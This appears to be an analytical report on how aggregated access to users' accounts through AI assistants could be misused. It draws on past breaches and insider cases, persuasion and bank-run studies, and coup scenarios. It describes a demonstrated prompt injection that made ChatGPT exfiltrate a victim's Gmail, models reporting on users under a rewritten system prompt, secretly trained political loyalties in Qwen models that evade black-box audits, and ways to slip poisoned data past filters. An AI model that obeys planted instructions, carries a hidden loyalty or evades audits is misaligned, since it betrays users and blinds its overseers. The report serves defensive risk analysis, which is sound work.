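Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) reports that the attackers targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the data of 7. One of the 36 belonged to an elected official in the Netherlands. According to Tidy and Molloy's *Twitter hack*, the attackers advertised a Bitcoin scam to millions of followers from accounts including those of Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Kanye West and Bill Gates. The scam brought in nearly $120,000, according to Security Affairs. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange with no control over Twitter, limited the damage considerably by blocking more than 1,100 of its customers from sending about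 $280,000 more.

Twitter is the only one of the four companies whose intruders are known to have posted messages in the account owners' names. They did so from only 45 accounts, perhaps because the fraud required only a few celebrities, and perhaps because they had to take over each account separately. Drift's attackers used software to do the equivalent work.

Twitter cut off the intruders' access to its internal systems. While it was still working out which accounts they controlled, it also stopped many other accounts from posting or changing their passwords, and it let many of them post again late the same day. It could do this without asking the owners because it controlled every account from one place, which was also why its support tools were worth stealing. For some hours, a private company decided which of its users could post. The decision was reasonable in the circumstances, but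 it is also a documented case of the legitimate holder of that control acting on a great many accounts at once.

### Two failures that worked one user at a time

In August 2026 Anthropic signed some Claude users out by revoking their login sessions, the stored data that keep a browser signed in. Malware on the users' own computers had copied their sessions, and someone had then picked out those for Claude and used up the victims' paid allowance. Anthropic also removed the users' saved payment cards and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised. *Infostealers Are Hijacking Claude Sessions and Draining Subscriptions* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's notice to the users.

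These thefts happened, but Anthropic's notice does not say how many there were. It describes stolen usage and does not mention mail or files. It is reasonable to infer that connected accounts were also at risk, because a thief inside a Claude session could presumably have asked Claude to read them.

One of the malware families was LummaC2, another name for the Lumma Stealer that had infected the Context.ai employee. The employee's infected laptop led to a store of other people's tokens, whereas a user's infected laptop exposed that user's Claude account. Someone who wanted a million Claude accounts by infecting users' computers would need a million infected computers. But revocation works less well against this kind of theft, because malware still on the computer when the user logs in again can copy the new session too. By contrast, one revocation in the Drift case shut the attackers out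 of hundreds of Salesforce accounts.

The second failure was a flaw in ChatGPT that Check Point Research, part of a security company, made public on 8 September 2026. ChatGPT runs code in a container, a closed environment that is supposed to have no contact with other users' containers. But all the containers could reach one internal service, from which they installed software. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that a container could attach text to an item on that service and that any other container could read it. Two accounts could therefore pass messages to each other.

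Check Point's researchers used this to read a test victim's mail. The victim's ChatGPT first had to receive a planted instruction. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the user could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one, or use a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that another person has configured. When the victim next sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it, but also collected the attacker's command from the shared service, fetched data from the victim's connected Gmail account and left the result where the attacker's account could pick it up. The victim's only clue was a label beside the answer, which ChatGPT logged after it had read the mail, according to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) (roughly, "Security hole discovered in ChatGPT").

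TechRadar's headline makes this sound like something that strangers did. It was a demonstration, and Security Arsenal, a security vendor's blog and not a strong source, knew of no reports of real abuse when it covered the finding. OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the internal service out of use. (Check Point also traces the later compromise of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to the same shared service.)

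The attacker in this demonstration steered the assistant into using the victim's permission in the normal way, without taking a token from OpenAI's store. Check Point calls an assistant in this position a "coerced insider" because the model need not be malicious and only has to follow text it should not have trusted. Researchers at Radware, another security firm, did something similar a year earlier with instructions hidden in an email.

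Through the ChatGPT flaw, a pasted prompt would have reached only one person. A popular custom GPT might have exposed many mailboxes, because it would have carried the same hidden instruction for everyone who used it. Each user would still have had to open the custom GPT, whereas Drift's customers lost their data without doing anything.

### How long the access lasted

In the four cases that went through a company, most of the lost time came before the company understood what was happening.

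| Company | How the intruders got in | Misuse of accounts began | Company recognised it | Access ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | fault in the code, July 2017 | 14 September 2018 | 25 September | within two days |
| Twitter | calls to staff, 15 July 2020 | 15 July | 15 July | the same day |
| Salesloft | GitHub account, March 2025 | 8 August | 19 August at the latest | 20 August for Salesforce, about 28 August for email |
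| Context.ai | infected computer, February 2026 | March | break-in in March, token theft in April | no date published |

Where the dates are public, companies cancelled the stolen credentials within two days of learning which ones the attackers had. Learning this took eleven days at Facebook, up to eleven at Salesloft and around a month at Context.ai. First estimates were also unreliable. Facebook first estimated that 50 million tokens had been stolen and later lowered the figure to 30 million, while Salesloft and Context.ai both missed a whole category of stolen tokens at first. Even Trend Micro, writing later, first dated the Context.ai break-in to June 2024 and had to correct the date by 20 months.

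These dates probably make revocation look more effective than it is, because they come only from breaches that someone noticed. Twitter's attackers posted an obvious scam from some of the most-watched accounts in the world, and Facebook's caused a spike in video uploads. An attacker who slowly read a few thousand well-chosen mailboxes through the provider's normal software would be much harder to notice. Revocation also doesn't recover data that has already been copied, so whoever exported the Salesforce records in August 2025 presumably still has them.

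The companies also wanted the intruders out. Salesloft revoked its own product's tokens, and Twitter locked its own users' accounts. If the provider's leadership, or a government giving the provider orders, held the access instead, the services that accept the tokens or the users themselves would have to decide whether to cut it off. None of the four cases tested whether they would notice or act.

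These cases show that attackers steal tokens in bulk, that one employee's consent can open another company's systems, and that cancelling tokens works against an outsider. They are much weaker evidence about a seizure of power. As far as is known, the attackers wanted passwords, profile data and Bitcoin. Nobody obtained the whole token store of a leading assistant. At Facebook, the attackers could log in as 29 million people but mainly copied their profiles, and at Twitter, they posted as other people from 45 accounts. No known attacker has acted in the owners' names on anything like Facebook's scale.

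## What a holder could do in many accounts at once

A holder of aggregated access could read people's accounts, influence what they see and choose, write to others in their names, move their money, delete their files or lock them out, and use their accounts to get into further ones. These six acts need different permissions, and having many accounts helps with some much more than others. No holder is yet known to have done any of them on a large scale through a leading assistant. The evidence comes from experiments, simulations and bank failures, and how these acts could serve a bid for power is inferred from it.

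### Reading

Reading people's accounts requires only the most common permission, and until recently the main obstacle was labour. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of the East German secret police's records, full-time Stasi officers in postal uniforms worked in hidden rooms at the country's 15 letter-sorting offices. They screened all letters against set criteria. Picking out an envelope takes seconds, but someone then has to read the letter and interpret it alongside everything else the sender has written.

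The Enron emails give a rough idea of how much labour it would take to read many people's mail by hand. About half a million messages sent and received by 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company, became public in 2002. A clerk who spent 30 seconds on each would need about two working years to read them all. At that rate, a secret service would need about 1.4 million clerks for a year to read 100 million mailboxes of the same size, and most of the messages would be mundane.

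Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, gave the Enron mail to language models instead. A search of the whole collection for passwords and similar secrets cost $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models, and a language model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional scanning tool. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's mail and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. From one man's emails, the model worked out that one woman was his wife, because they discussed groceries, and that he was having an affair with another. Nobody had asked it about affairs. (The emails had been public for more than twenty years, so the model may have come across them in training.)

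Running Claude on all 150 mailboxes would have cost several thousand dollars, perhaps $20 to $40 each. At that price, 100 million mailboxes would cost $2 to $4 billion. But a holder could scan everything with a cheap model for around 50 cents a mailbox and run a better one on only the most promising 1%, for a total of about $80 million. Modern mailboxes are larger than Enron's, which raises the cost, but equally capable models have become much cheaper. Carlini and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini was better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price.

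Criminals used to choose between studying one valuable target closely and attacking millions of people in the same crude way, because tailoring an attack took human effort. Capable models let them tailor attacks to millions of people. The same applies to someone who wants power rather than money. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes how detailed knowledge about people could be used for blackmail, or help a state identify protesters and enforce repressive laws. A holder with access to everyone's mail could have a model search it for judges with secrets or officers who are unhappy, without knowing in advance who they are.

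Searches for rare things produce many false hits. When Carlini's team had a model look through a million web images for sensitive financial information, it flagged 210, of which 12 were real. A blackmailer can discard the 198 false hits, but a government that arrests people based on such a list would mostly arrest the wrong ones, and it may tolerate those errors.

Some people want tools of this kind. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) reports that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it attributed to China, whose users had used ChatGPT to debug code for a tool that looked for human rights demonstrations on social media and passed its findings to the authorities. A holder who could steer the assistant but had no access tokens could also have the assistant itself inform on users. In *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026), nearly all the tested models, when given a rewritten system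 prompt, reported what they had read in 75% to 97% of scenarios.

Once the permission exists, very little stops a holder from reading. Nothing would go missing from Ruth's account to alert her, and Google would see the usual software using the usual token. Nobody can make the holder forget what it has read.

### Influencing what users see and choose

Someone who can steer an assistant can influence users in conversation without access to their accounts. Account access adds other ways to influence them, such as choosing which emails go at the top of a summary or which supplier to recommend, but nearly all the evidence is about conversation.

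In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, cite this as a blatant example of something a company could do covertly. To test the covert version, they built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade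 them on the subject.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point of support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade, raising the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations. 40% of its users never saw it do so, even though the researchers had chosen a topic with many openings and, when exposure stayed low, added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Its arguments were also weak, with a median of 54 words per conversation, against 212 in the open chat. The researchers estimated that the effect on people who received the argument was 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Users with more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but their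 views did not shift any further than those of users with few.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) shows how persuasive AI can be when people talk with it. The study compared AI with various human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the amount given by 21.3 points, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6.

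The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, which would help a dishonest holder. But the participants had volunteered for a study, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those whom Hackenburg and colleagues questioned again five to ten months later.

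The covert effect of 1 point has a 95% confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7 points. Across 50 million users, that is anything from 800,000 votes lost to 1.85 million gained. This is one reason a holder can't count on the 500,000 changed votes that the 1-point estimate would give.

The experiment's chatbot argued against each person's existing view, whichever that was, but a holder who wanted one particular result would gain nothing from persuading users who already agreed. Many users also don't vote. If 60% of the 50 million vote and half of those already support the holder's side, 15 million people remain. 1% of them is 150,000, with an interval from −240,000 to 555,000.

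Even 150,000 is probably too high. It comes from counting survey answers about a little-discussed policy as votes, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election. They also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, and asked for their views just as the treatment ended. Ordinary use offers fewer chances to persuade people. In the last week of September 2026, with midterm elections approaching, only about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. Any changed votes would also be scattered across the country, mostly in places where the result wasn't close.

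A determined company might have more influence than the experiment did, however. The researchers gave the model a restrained instruction, didn't train it to persuade, and didn't connect it to anyone's accounts. A holder who had read people's mail might be able to pick out undecided voters in a marginal district and concentrate on them. Neither study tested an assistant that leaves things out, such as one party's messages from a summary. A user would find such an omission harder to notice than an argument.

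### Writing to people in users' names

A holder with permission to send email could write to Ruth's clients and her sister as Ruth. They would trust a message in her name more than one from a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that existing relationships can make text messages unusually effective. The people who broke into Twitter in 2020 relied on the fame of a few account owners, but a holder with enough mailboxes could reach almost everyone through somebody they knew.

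Email providers filter spam and limit how much each account can send. These measures work against a few accounts that each send many messages, but much less well against many accounts that each send one.

Recipients are a better defence because they reply or telephone, and the owner may also see the message in her sent mail. Suppose millions of people received a false message from a friend on the morning of an election, saying that their polling station had closed. The truth would probably come out within an hour or two, but some people would already have made other plans. The owners could not take the messages back. They could disown them, but once the public knows that forged messages are coming from real accounts, anyone can disown a genuine one.

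### Moving money

Few assistants can move users' money, and ChatGPT cannot. The brokerage Robinhood, however, has launched trading by agents, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. In November 2026 Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that large banks were reporting agents that tried to act in retail customers' accounts, but he did not say how many accounts were affected. According to Bot Mutiny's *Federal Reserve Governor Warns Agents Could Speed Up Bank Runs* (2026), banks cannot verify every agent's identity or whether the customer gave permission.

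A holder with permission to make payments could steal money, but withdrawing from many accounts at once might do more damage. A bank lends out most of what its customers deposit, so it can't repay them all at once. Customers who expect others to withdraw therefore have good reason to go first, which can cause a bank run. During the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, depositors asked for more than $40 billion in one day. In *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs*, Krogstrup, Sangill and von Sicard (2024) call the speed of that spring's withdrawals unprecedented and say that digital technology accelerated them. Barr worries that agents watching interest rates and signs of trouble could make a run happen within minutes.

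In simulation, AI depositors can start a bank run without anyone organising it. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with fifteen depositors, all run by the same language model. Over twelve rounds, the depositors decided whether to withdraw. The bank would have survived if they had stayed, and nobody told them to cause trouble. Across seven leading models, 77% of the banks failed. When depositors could form coalitions whose members bound themselves to stay, the failure rate dropped to 26%.

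*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a European Central Bank bulletin, reached a milder conclusion. In its simulations, simpler learning algorithms were prone to extreme runs, while language models ran less often but behaved unpredictably. This is compatible with the result from Fu and colleagues. Anand's agents were deciding whether to hold or redeem fund shares, according to Central Banking's *AI architecture ‘a source of financial instability’*. Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which either outcome was possible, so their 77% is not a forecast for real banks.

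Shared models make matters worse because they remove the protection that large numbers normally give. A standard formula shows how. If N agents each have losses with variance σ², and any two agents' losses have correlation ρ, the variance of the average loss is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

If the agents' mistakes are uncorrelated, the variance of their average error shrinks towards zero as the number of agents grows. If they share a model and their mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, that variance never falls below 30% of a single agent's, however many agents there are. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves a similar result for the average size of the worst losses, though its numbers are illustrative. A holder who gave every account the same instruction would push the correlation towards 1. Finance already depends on few suppliers. The top three provided 44%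 of the third-party AI models at British financial firms in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026).

Central bankers worry about agents that happen to react the same way, whereas a holder could choose the bank and the day. But the holder would need many accounts. If customers who let an assistant make payments kept an average of $10,000 at the bank, withdrawing $40 billion would take 4 million of them. If one customer in five had given that permission, the bank would need 20 million customers, and a bank that large could probably withstand the loss much better than Silicon Valley Bank could.

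A holder would therefore need to frighten other depositors. In the simulations of *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026), distress spread between banks whose depositors belonged to the same communities, even when the second bank was sounder than the first. PYMNTS's *The Next Bank Run May Start With an AI Hack* suggests that after a wave of account takeovers, customers who believed their money was unsafe might start moving it. So a theft might start a run even if banks stopped it within an hour.

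A bank run by AI agents is unlikely for now. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Inertia helps even against a malicious holder, because it can't make payments from the accounts of people who haven't got round to giving their assistant permission.

### Deleting, and locking people out

Connected assistants can often delete or overwrite files, as ChatGPT can in Google Drive. Carlini and colleagues observe that criminals who encrypt files for ransom have less leverage over people who keep backups or store most of their files in the cloud. An assistant with permission to change cloud files can reach the copies those people rely on.

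The damage is usually reversible. Deleted files normally stay in a trash folder for a while, and the Gmail permission that ChatGPT requests doesn't allow deletion that skips the trash. It also doesn't let the assistant change Ruth's Google password, so a holder couldn't use it directly to lock her out of Google.

Disrupting many accounts at once would strain recovery. If a help desk could restore 10,000 accounts a day, it would take almost three years to restore 10 million. A host that could restore them all with software would need far less time, much as Facebook reset access tokens in bulk in 2018. But even one day of disruption might be enough for a holder if election officials had to publish results that day or an opposition party had to organise a protest.

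Users would notice missing files within hours. They would take longer to notice small changes to a file, and backups made in the meantime would contain the altered version.

### Getting from one account into others

*Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the software site martinfowler.com, points out that many services send password resets by email. Anyone who can read a mailbox can therefore often take over accounts that its owner never connected to an assistant. For example, someone with permission to read Ruth's mail may be able to gain full control of her online shop.

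Password resets are the strongest reason not to treat read-only access as harmless, because a holder who can read a user's email can use the reset links sent there to take over her other accounts. A second check that doesn't go through email, such as a code from an app on her phone, would stop most of these takeovers. Services would also see a surge in password resets, and owners would soon find that their old passwords no longer worked.

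Recovery would be slow, because cancelling the assistant's token does not secure the accounts the holder has already entered. Ruth would have to recover each one through the company that runs it. Access to work accounts is more serious, as the Vercel breach showed.

The table compares the six kinds of act. The times in the last column are rough estimates that assume the holder makes some effort to avoid attention where the act allows it.

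| Act | Permission it needs | What numbers add | Main defences in 2026 | Can it be undone? | Time until someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Read | Finds rare secrets and groups of people without a list of targets | Almost none | No | Months, perhaps never |
| Influencing | None in conversation, read or write elsewhere | Many small shifts, useful mainly in close contests | Users' suspicion, comparison of answers by outsiders | Mostly fades | Weeks or months |
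| Writing in users' names | Send | Reaches people through someone they know | Recipients' doubts, spam filters | No, but owners can disown it | Minutes to hours |
| Moving money | Pay or trade | Larger total, pressure on a single bank | Few permissions to pay, fraud checks, payment limits | Often, if banks act quickly | Minutes to days |
| Deleting or locking out | Change or delete | Overloads recovery | Trash folders, backups | Usually | Hours |
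| Reaching further accounts | Read mail | Each mailbox may open several accounts | Second checks outside email | Yes, one account at a time | Hours to days |

### Would existing checks prevent mass action?

Fraud checks, payment limits and read-only permissions already make it nearly impossible for a holder to move money out of many accounts at once. Most assistants have no permission to make payments, and a bank that suddenly saw millions of payments from the same software could stop them together.

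Limits on individual payments protect less than they seem to, because they don't limit the total. A cap of $500 per customer still allows $5 billion across 10 million customers. If fraud checks stopped 95% of that, $250 million would get through. If a holder took small amounts from a few thousand accounts each week, the thefts might not stand out from ordinary fraud, but they would also bring in much less.

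Fraud checks may become less reliable as people use agents more, because they depend partly on knowing how a customer normally behaves. American Banker describes how it has become difficult to decide whether to trust a login by the customer's own agent. Barr recommends explicit consent for each action and technical limits on what agents can do, as reported in 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026) (roughly, "Fed governor Barr says AI agents may increase the risk of future bank runs"). Such consent helps against a holder who controls the assistant's software only if the bank asks for it through its own app.

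Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring cannot substitute for prevention where an act is irreversible. Their proof partly assumes its conclusion, because it takes for granted that no review can intercept such an act before it takes effect. A bank can make that review possible by holding large transfers for a day, and a mail host could do the same with unusual bulk messages. Neither can usefully delay someone who only reads messages or account records, because that person has the information as soon as the request succeeds.

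Read-only permissions prevent a holder from sending, paying or deleting in the connected account. They still allow reading, which may be the most useful of the six to someone who wants power, and reading a mailbox exposes password resets.

### Open acts and quiet ones

Owners, recipients or banks notice forged messages, mass payments and deletions, and the services that issued the tokens can then cancel the tokens. A holder that acts this openly should expect to lose access soon, as most past intruders did once companies knew which credentials they had. It therefore has to get what it wants from a few hours of use.

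Quiet acts can continue for much longer, but each one achieves less. A slightly slanted answer changes very little, and a secret found in an account has no effect until someone uses it. Using it can also expose the holder, since a blackmailed official may wonder who had access to his mail.

In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation moved attitudes about ten times as far as the covert campaign. It also raised participants' ratings of whether the chatbot was trying to persuade them about twelve times as much, by 1.55 standard deviations compared with 0.13. Even the covert group became a little less willing to keep using the chatbot. This is one experiment on one topic, and the two ratings have different comparison groups, but it gives no sign that a company could have the larger effect without users noticing the attempt to persuade them.

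The same tension limits how often a holder can repeat a visible act. If each act independently has a chance d of exposing the whole operation, the probability that the operation is still secret after n acts is (1 − d)^n. Suppose that one forged email in 10,000 leads to exposure. The holder then has a 37% chance of remaining undiscovered after 10,000 emails, and less than a 1% chance after 50,000. If reading a mailbox leads to exposure only once in a billion times, the holder could read 100 million mailboxes and still have a 90% chance of secrecy. Both rates are invented, and a single suspicious employee could expose either operation on the first day. But reading a mailbox is probably much less likely to lead to exposure than forging an email, because the owner and her correspondents can see a forged email but can't see a holder reading.

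A holder could also combine reading mail with sending messages. It might read quietly for a year to learn which accounts mattered and who was likely to resist, then use that knowledge to send messages on a single morning. If its access were revoked the next day, the messages would already have gone out and the holder would still have a year's worth of users' mail.

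## Company leaders and insiders

The people with the easiest route into many accounts at once work for the company that runs the assistant. They don't need to infect a laptop or find a flaw in the code. But no single person there necessarily controls all the access. A chief executive, an engineer and a group that trains a hidden disposition into the model would each start with a different part of it.

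### What each could reach alone

A chief executive has authority over the token store, the serving software, the model weights, the standing instructions and the update channel, but usually can't operate any of them. If he wanted the assistant to search politicians' mail, someone else would have to write the code, and in a well-run company another person would have to approve it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI systems, that this may not stop him because senior leaders can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that might expose them.

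An employee with privileged access may be able to act alone, but usually in only one part of the system. An engineer who can edit the standing instructions can steer the assistant in every conversation, even without being able to read any tokens. An administrator of the token store can copy the encrypted tokens, but a careful company gives the decryption keys to someone else. Researchers who train the model work directly with its data and weights, and Banerjee and Aarne note that they attract less attention than executives do.

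A small group might instead plant a secret loyalty in the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 conference paper, defines this as a model advancing a particular person's or organisation's interests without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. The group would not hold the access to user accounts itself, but it could steer the model without touching the company's systems again after training.

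The table assumes a large company that divides its work in the usual way. In a small startup, one engineer may be able to do everything.

| | Can reach alone | Kind of control | What might give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Little by hand, everything by giving orders | Custody and steering | A colleague who refuses or talks |
| Privileged employee | Usually one system, such as the standing instructions | Custody or steering, rarely both | Access logs, or strange answers that users notice |
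| Group planting a loyalty | The model weights | Steering only | The training data |

The executive's need for colleagues is an important protection, and AI is weakening it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. An executive who can have an AI system write and install a change has fewer people to keep quiet. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 5% chance of revealing it in any year. If ten people know, the secret has a 60% chance of lasting one year and an 8% chance of lasting five. If only two know, it has a 60% chance of lasting five years.

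### Insiders who have misused their access

Ali Alzabarah joined Twitter in August 2013 as a site reliability engineer, whose job is to keep the service running. According to the criminal complaint quoted in WNYC's *2 Former Twitter Employees Charged With Spying For Saudi Arabia*, he accessed the data of more than 6,000 users without authorisation between 21 May and 18 November 2015. Saudi police had sent Twitter emergency requests for information about at least 33 of those users. Another account he allegedly accessed belonged to Omar Abdulaziz, a prominent dissident who later became close to the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

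The data included email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which can reveal a user's location, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* states that Alzabarah and a colleague, Ahmad Abouammo, gave Saudi officials information about dissidents and critics. Fortune (2019) reported the charges in November 2019, four years after the last lookup. A court later convicted Abouammo.

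Alzabarah averaged about 33 accounts a day. At that pace, he would have needed more than 8,000 years to look through 100 million. He had an insider's access but no tool that could read and sort accounts in bulk. The prosecutors could also rely on his link to a foreign government. Banerjee and Aarne believe that no court has yet tested whether the main US computer crime law covers an employee who uses legitimate access to subvert a model.

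In May 2025, xAI's assistant Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's standing instructions that had bypassed the normal review. This single edit affected conversations with a great many users, but the answers were so odd that people noticed almost at once.

Two months later a new version, Grok 4, turned out to be consulting the views of xAI's founder, Elon Musk, before it answered some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), xAI described this as unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its origins. If xAI was right, a model can start deferring to its developer's founder without anyone having decided that it should.

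### How hard a secret loyalty is to find

An outsider who sees behaviour like Grok 4's can't easily tell whether it is accidental or comes from a loyalty that somebody planted. A careful group would plant a loyalty that showed itself much less often. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with such rarely shown loyalties and tried to detect them.

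They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available Chinese model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, on 60,237 artificial conversations. In some, the user held extreme views that would benefit one politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user to act, for example through sabotage or political violence. In others, the extreme views were missing or would have benefited a different politician, and the model refused. These refusals taught the models to be selective. In new conversations where the user held extreme views that would benefit the chosen politician, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. It did so in no more than 1 in 40 conversations without the extreme views, and no more than 1 in 100 about the wrong politician.

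Lamerton and Roger then audited the models without examining their internal workings. They used five methods with prepared prompts, including asking the model directly about its loyalties, writing the beginning of its answer for it, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 answers for each combination of model, method and level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Answers that exposed the loyalty |
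|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The above, and the condition that triggers this one | 0% |
| The beneficiary's name, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and method |

The three zeros cover 1,350 answers from the three models. The 17% is 5 of 30 answers from direct questioning of the middle-sized model. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that conducts whole conversations. Petri could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from untrained ones until it was given both the beneficiary and the condition. It then brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models, but the smallest untrained model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations.

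Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones so that the poisoned ones made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each of 100 random conversations from each mixture was. Of the conversations with the highest rating, 5 of 7, 3 of 5 and 1 of 3 were poisoned, respectively. These numbers are small, but one suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation. Even in the most diluted mixture, a random 100 has about a 96% chance of including at least one poisoned conversation.

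An insider has ways around this. He can study the company's filters first. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably check the data for the later stages of training less thoroughly than text from the internet. They describe a method called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned data got past an AI judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked. Somebody with access to the training process might also tamper with the monitors. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter.

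An auditor could search for a planted loyalty by testing each likely beneficiary under many possible conditions. With 50 beneficiaries, 200 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take 200,000 conversations. A company with hundreds of millions of users could probably afford this, although Lamerton and Roger call even a moderately broad search prohibitive. Thinking of the right condition to test is harder. An executive who had planted the loyalty would also be unlikely to commission an audit to find it.

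The experiment did not produce an assistant that works for someone else in people's mailboxes. The models were small, and they urged users to do things but took no action in any account. When Petri led the conversation, the models trained on diluted data showed the loyalty in only 3 of 300 audits. Planting the loyalty took the whole set of about 60,000 examples, whereas a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggers a fixed reply, worked after fewer than 1,000. Auditors who can look inside a model may be better at detecting the loyalty, because researchers have found other hidden behaviour that way. Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the ability to scheme for someone across many situations, but think this may change soon.

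### What the published scenarios describe

Writers on AI and the seizure of power have discussed secret loyalties at length but have said almost nothing about users' accounts. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. Advanced AI systems that are openly or secretly loyal to one leader could replace these people. A few people might also keep the most powerful AI for themselves. All of this requires AI far more capable than that of April 2025, and the coups the paper describes depend mainly on military robots, hacking and political strategy.

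Forethought comes closest to discussing AI assistants in a scenario where most military staff rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack the adviser and have it tell everyone at the same time that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This lets them steer an assistant on a large scale without needing access to anyone's account.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario in which the chief executive of a fictional company quietly takes power. In 2027 he has a private AI model that never refuses a request and keeps no logs. The main obstacle is the company's monitoring. To turn it off, he uses administrator permissions he has been collecting and gets the rest from a few submissive employees by pretending to investigate spies. Copies of his AI then retrain the company's models to serve him, and each generation passes the loyalty to the next. By late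 2028 these models advise nearly everyone, subtly sabotage his rivals and promote flattering stories about him on social media. He becomes the real power behind a president.

The group's members put the probability that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, if AI systems don't take over themselves. For someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of an AI takeover, that means an overall probability of 1.4% to 14%. The scenario also assumes that the company has a commanding lead and can give its models the aims it wants, that nobody can reliably check those aims, and that the chief executive is hungry for power. He never uses customers' accounts, so the 2% to 20% is not an estimate of the danger from account access.

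Amodei ranks AI companies fourth among the actors he worries about, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He admits that this is awkward to say. AI companies have the expertise and the computers, and some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they might "brainwash" through their products. The main things they lack are a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Amodei also doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is adequate to control them.

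Amodei's discussion of surveillance is more relevant to user accounts. He suggests that powerful AI could break into any computer system, read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government. He is mainly concerned there with governments, and he doesn't mention that a company could read users' email without breaking in if they had connected their mailboxes to its assistant.

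### From access to lasting power

The argument that account access could give an insider lasting power therefore has to be assembled from these pieces. It has four premises:

- The holder can use the accounts unseen.
- This gives the holder leverage over people who matter.
- The leverage outlasts discovery.
- Rivals and institutions cannot undo the result.

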